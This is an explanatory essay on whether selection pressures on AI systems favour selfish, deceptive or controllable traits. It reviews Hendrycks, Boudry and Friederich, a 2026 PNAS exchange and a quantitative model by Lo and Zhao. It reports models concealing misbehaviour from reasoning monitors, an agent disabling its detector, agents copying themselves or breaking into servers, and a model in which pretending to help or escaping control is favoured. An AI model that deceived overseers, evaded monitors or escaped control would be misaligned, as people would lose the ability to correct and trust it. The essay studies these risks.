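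| Closed AI model | The company | The company's training | The company, then its customers | The company |
| Open-weight AI model | Anyone who downloads it | The original developer, then anyone who fine-tunes or merges it | The original developer, then downloaders and users | Whoever runs it |

AI models may also influence which other software spreads. If a coding assistant often suggests a library, more new code will use it, and later assistants trained on that code may suggest it even more. Valverde and colleagues warn that this kind of loop could make software more uniform. The loop could also spread a library that no programmer had compared with the alternatives.

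### The case that competition is enough

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that AI development already meets Lewontin's three conditions, because there are many AI systems, some do better than others, and developers keep and copy some features more than others.

Hendrycks then argues that this selection will favour selfish traits. A company that lets AI make decisions without waiting for human approval may work faster and more cheaply than its rivals, who then have to do the same or lose business. Competing governments face similar pressure. The most effective AI agents spread, and Hendrycks expects them to "tend to be deceptive, power-seeking, and follow weak moral constraints".

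"Selfish" here describes an AI's effects, whatever its motives. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, gives the example of AIs that help people develop AIs that are more intelligent but happen to be harder to understand. It calls this selfish because people lose some control, even if everyone involved was happy with the help.

Animals evolve to cooperate mainly with relatives or with others that help them in return. Hendrycks doubts that these conditions would hold between people and AIs that surpass them in every kind of thinking. The AIs wouldn't be our relatives, and we might have little to offer them.

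The argument is convincing about the pressure on companies, because competition can push all of them into something none would choose alone. It is less convincing about the traits that would result, because a deceptive assistant might lose customers, and its maker could then retrain or withdraw it.

### The domestication argument

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but argue that the conditions are too easy to meet to predict which traits will evolve. They use Godfrey-Smith's idea of "Darwinian spaces", which places evolving populations on several scales instead of classing each as either under natural selection or not. The scales include how accurately features are copied, how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck, and whether small changes have small effects on fitness.

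AI development is unlike typical natural selection in several ways. Developers borrow ideas freely from competitors, so AI systems inherit from more than one or two parents. Developers also make large, planned changes. Most importantly for Boudry and Friederich, people with some foresight choose which systems to keep.

Dog breeders favoured meek, obedient dogs and often killed or refused to breed those that attacked people. This selection meets all three of Lewontin's conditions, but it produced nearly the opposite of selfishness. Like Godfrey-Smith, Hendrycks gives little weight to the difference between natural and artificial selection. Boudry and Friederich reply that this difference strongly affects which traits evolve, and the contrast between wolves and dogs supports them.

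One test for domestication is whether people control reproduction. By this test AI is domesticated, since GPT-5 was built by people rather than evolving from GPT-4 through competition in the wild. By the same test, house cats are at best partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates.

Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that domestication doesn't guarantee safety. People have bred some dogs to be vicious, and an army could select AI systems for killing. They claim only that selection will tend to produce what the selectors want.

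Boudry and Friederich also argue that competition can make a technology safer. Airlines compete partly on safety, and the legal settlements that followed the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power became safer too, under strict regulation. But these examples favour their argument, because a plane crash is obvious and investigators can usually trace its cause. Customers have much less reason to abandon an AI product if its harm appears slowly or falls on somebody else. Boudry and Friederich note that AI has more uses and is harder to understand, which makes it more difficult to regulate.

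### How well people have to choose

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, work out when selection would favour AI that helps people. In their model, an AI system can spend a share c of its resources on helping or use everything to make more copies of itself. People reward a helpful system with probability s and a selfish one with probability 1 − s. A reward adds a fraction B to the usual number of copies. Helping pays for itself when

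(2s − 1)B ≥ c.

Suppose helping uses 10 per cent of a system's resources and a reward adds 20 per cent more copies. If people judge correctly 90 per cent of the time, helpful systems gain an average of (0.9 − 0.1) × 20 = 16 per cent more from rewards than selfish ones do. This is more than the 10 per cent they use on helping, so selection favours systems that always help. If people judge correctly only 70 per cent of the time, the gain is 8 per cent, and selfish systems copy themselves faster.

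Some helping can survive even then. Copies of a model share weights and hardware, so they can fail together, and people may prefer to restore the helpful ones. Suppose such failures occur in 2 per cent of generations, helping still uses 10 per cent of resources, and people give no other rewards. If only people can restore failed systems, and they judge perfectly which ones are helpful, selection favours a lineage that helps 20 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent accuracy this falls to about 8 per cent, and below about 86 per cent selection favours no helping. Even with perfect judgement, helping disappears once the AI's own ability to recover reaches about a fifth of what people provide.

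These numbers are invented, and real AI systems do more than choose between helping and copying. But the model shows that the domestication argument depends on people recognising the behaviour they want and on AI continuing to need people. AI companies now earn money by selling help, which strongly rewards AI that seems helpful, but rewards AI that actually helps only to the extent that customers can tell the difference.

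### Breeder and ecosystem scenarios

Müller and colleagues published their warning about evolvable AI in the journal PNAS in April 2026. They describe a breeder scenario, where people control reproduction, and an ecosystem scenario, where nobody does. The first is close to what Boudry and Friederich call domestication, and the second is what they call going feral. Both groups think the ecosystem scenario would be much more dangerous, and Müller and colleagues also think the breeder scenario could turn into it.

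One of their reasons is that breeding AI for intelligence might make it better at escaping, whereas breeding cows for milk doesn't make them better at it. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, an essay on the PNAS paper, Boudry replies that chess programs became far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves in a game. Companies will pay for general AI agents that are better at finding security flaws, and getting better at that also makes an agent better at breaking into servers. This removes one obstacle to escaping, though it doesn't give the agent any tendency to escape.

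Another reason is that AI passes through several rounds of selection. A company may select for docility, but a platform may then select for whatever keeps people's attention, and criminals may select for skill at attacking computers. If the model's weights are open, each of them can also modify the model and pass it on.

Müller and colleagues expect an ecosystem to produce cheats and parasites, as Tierra did. The NESS's *Evolving AI* (2026) quotes their view that selfish replication "reliably gives rise to cheating, parasitism, deception, and manipulation". They don't think this has happened yet. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, they acknowledge that people still maintain AI and that deployment rules limit open-ended evolution.

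They also warn that partial control could make things worse by favouring whatever evades it. Lo and Zhao's model includes a similar effect. In one example, people reduce the number of copies made by any system they judge to be selfish, but they misjudge 10 per cent of systems. Helping uses 10 per cent of a system's resources, pretending to help uses 15 per cent and escaping human control uses 20 per cent. The table gives each type's growth as a share of what a selfish system would achieve without a penalty:

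| Penalty | Selfish | Helpful | Pretends to help | Escapes control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

In this example, helpful systems win only if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent. Selfish systems stay ahead if the penalty is weaker, while a more severe one favours systems that pretend, because people sometimes penalise helpful systems by mistake. Better judgement would raise the upper limit, so the example supports improving tests before increasing penalties.

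The effects of successful control may not last either. If people lifted the penalties and stopped favouring helpful systems, and helping used 5 per cent of a helpful system's resources, the ratio of helpful to selfish systems would fall to about 8 per cent of its starting value in 50 AI generations (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077).

Boudry expects that feral AI would lead to an arms race, like the one between computer viruses and security software, rather than catastrophe. The history of computer viruses is only weak evidence for this prediction, because people write nearly all the useful new versions. Defenders haven't yet faced software that invents its own improvements and passes them on.

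### The exchange of July 2026

PNAS published Boudry's letter "Domesticated, not feral" and *Reply to Boudry* by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026). Boudry then responded in an essay, *What Does AI Want?*. Both sides agree that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat, but Boudry thinks the PNAS paper exaggerates how close it is.

Müller and colleagues argue that even breeding AI systems could go wrong, because people can judge a complex system only by its behaviour, and tests may miss rare disasters. Boudry agrees this is a risk but points out that dog breeders also judged by behaviour and appearance, without understanding genetics. Their disagreement is factual, about how often such failures occur and how bad they are.

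Testing can miss rare faults. If a system passes n independent tests without failing, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95 per cent confidence). After 10,000 successful tests, it could still fail about 300 times in a million uses. A fault in a model is also present in every copy, whereas a fault that a dog breeder misses affects only that dog and its descendants.

**Deception.** Müller and colleagues argue that deception gives AI systems power over people, whether it evolved or came from training. Boudry denies that current language models deceive in the biological sense. Misleading wing markings help a moth survive and leave more offspring, but a deployed chatbot doesn't leave more copies of itself by misleading somebody. Boudry thinks it is only continuing a text based on its training data.

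Much of this is about how to define deception, since a false answer can mislead a tester whether or not the chatbot gains from it. The factual question is whether misleading behaviour affects which versions people keep. Boudry expects it to count against a model, because companies retrain models caught misleading people. But retraining can teach a model to hide the behaviour. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models concealed the misbehaviour instead of stopping it. The Darwin Gödel Machine agent that disabled its detector likewise outscored one that worked on the fault itself. Boudry and Friederich would call deception Darwinian only if it built up gradually over many generations, which it did in neither case.

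Müller and colleagues cite tests in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting or by breaking into other machines. They acknowledge that evolution didn't produce this ability, but say it makes an ecosystem possible. Boudry replies that AI has always been under "total domestication". Both sides can accept the test results, because the copies didn't evolve, but they disagree about what will happen next.

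But "total" now looks too strong. Lo and Zhao describe a 2026 test at OpenAI in which about 700 of roughly 1,200 AI agents helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This is good evidence that a test environment may not contain the agents inside it, although an intrusion isn't reproduction.

**The comparison with Covid.** The PNAS paper asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the Covid virus came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for a very long time, while AI has no such history. Müller and colleagues replied that they had meant that the possible routes to a pandemic were known beforehand and that stricter rules could have restricted them. Boudry doubts that anyone could have listed every route.

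It is an open question how much AI would have to evolve in the wild before it became dangerous. Boudry expects that AI would need thousands of generations of blind selection to develop a drive for self-preservation, unless somebody programmed it in. Müller and colleagues expect AI to evolve faster than organisms because it can inherit what it learns and design its own changes, but no experiment has yet measured how much faster.

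Müller and colleagues argue that when society could collapse, people should prepare for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. Boudry replies that refusing a technology can also do harm, citing among other examples how opponents of genetic modification helped to block Golden Rice, a crop modified to prevent vitamin A deficiency. More evidence about AI could narrow this disagreement but not end it, because the two sides also disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

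In practice, Boudry's position is closer to that of Müller and colleagues than this suggests. He supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, which would have few drawbacks because hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to release one. Müller and colleagues also want controls on fine-tuned and merged models. The disagreement about precaution matters for these controls because they would affect many ordinary developers.

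A week after the reply, PNAS published another letter. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until somebody makes it measurable. They would assess five properties of an AI system:

- whether it can copy itself or start new instances
- whether its prompts, memories, code or other features persist in later versions
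- whether it has ways of changing them
- whether something, such as user engagement or evading removal, favours some variants over others
- whether it can reach outside resources, such as web browsers, cloud computers or robots

They would also require developers of high-impact agents to record each system's ancestry, and would bar agents from obtaining cloud computing on their own.

The list helps because a system can have some of these properties and still not evolve. The AI agents that copied themselves across four servers underwent no selection, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents couldn't reproduce until an outside program picked them. Rana and Singh's question, "Can this system become a lineage?", is more precise than asking whether AI is feral. But they give prohibitions without quantities, so regulators would still have to decide how much of each property to allow.

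### When many people choose and nobody is in charge

Boudry compares the market for AI to the breeding of medieval crops, which thousands of farmers shaped without a central plan. Darwin called a similar process "unconscious selection", in which people keep the animals or plants they prefer and gradually change a breed without intending to. Müller and colleagues think a market with many selectors is more like an ecology than like breeding. Some philosophers would see no need to choose between the two comparisons. *The causes of COVID-19* quotes Robert Brandon's view that artificial selection is just one type of natural selection.

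People who choose a product don't necessarily choose all of its traits. Suppose two AI assistants, A and B, are equally good, but B stores its notes about the user in a form that no other assistant can read. Because leaving B is more trouble, only 2 per cent of its users look for a new assistant each month, compared with 5 per cent of A's. Everyone who looks picks A or B at random. B will end up with about 71 per cent of the users, although nobody prefers it. If developers then imitate the more popular product, assistants that are hard to leave will become more common.

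It is therefore better to classify selection trait by trait. If users compare the assistants' answers and pick the more accurate one, they are artificially selecting for accuracy. Being hard to leave is a trait that spreads because it helps an assistant survive, without anyone choosing it. That is natural selection, even though people make every decision along the way. Deliberate selection and unintended effects of being raised by people both shaped domestic animals too, according to *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of how domesticated species go wild.

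Boudry argues that having many selectors makes it less likely that AI will converge on one selfish type, just as different owners produced many kinds of dog. This argument works for traits on which people's preferences differ, but not for traits that help a product spread regardless of what people want from it, such as being easy to copy or hard to stop using. Having varied selectors also doesn't guarantee varied results, as the competition between programming languages suggests.

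Having many selectors also makes the process harder to stop. A company can withdraw a closed model, but nobody can recall every copy of an open one. People pay for the computers that run open models and decide which models to keep, but no one controls their copying as a whole.

AI models still depend on people wanting to run them. This could change if AI agents earned money, rented their own computers and chose which models to run. Models could then spread because they helped agents earn money and copy themselves, even if no person liked the result. Boudry and Friederich point out that intelligent AIs might plan their own successors, which wouldn't be blind selection. But people would no longer choose which models get copied, so there would be no reason to expect the results to suit them.

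### Could people and AI reproduce together?

The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey has proposed that people and AI could instead become parts of one evolving unit. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, he compares this to earlier major transitions, such as the one in which free-living cells became mitochondria.

The proposal needs little technology. Each person would have an AI device that adapts to its owner, and each would affect how well the other does. Parents would copy the contents of their devices to their children's devices, so a child would inherit both its parents' genes and what their devices had learned. If some combinations of person and device led to more surviving children, selection could act on the combination.

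Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, argue that growing dependence between people and AI could move them toward becoming a single evolutionary individual. According to a press notice from the German science news service idw, many past evolutionary transitions involved a loss of autonomy, and the outcome will depend more on societies and institutions than on the technology.

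Passing devices from parent to child would tie the AI's success to the family's, much as mitochondria depend on the cells that carry them. But AI can also spread between unrelated people, and it changes much faster than families do. Lo and Zhao estimate that 25 to 120 cycles of training and release fit into one human generation. If a company replaced the device's software in each cycle, the child might inherit little of what the parents' device had learned. If families kept their own versions instead, selection on the combination of family and AI would be very slow. At 25 years per generation, a combination with a 10 per cent advantage would take about 6,900 years to spread through a population of a million.
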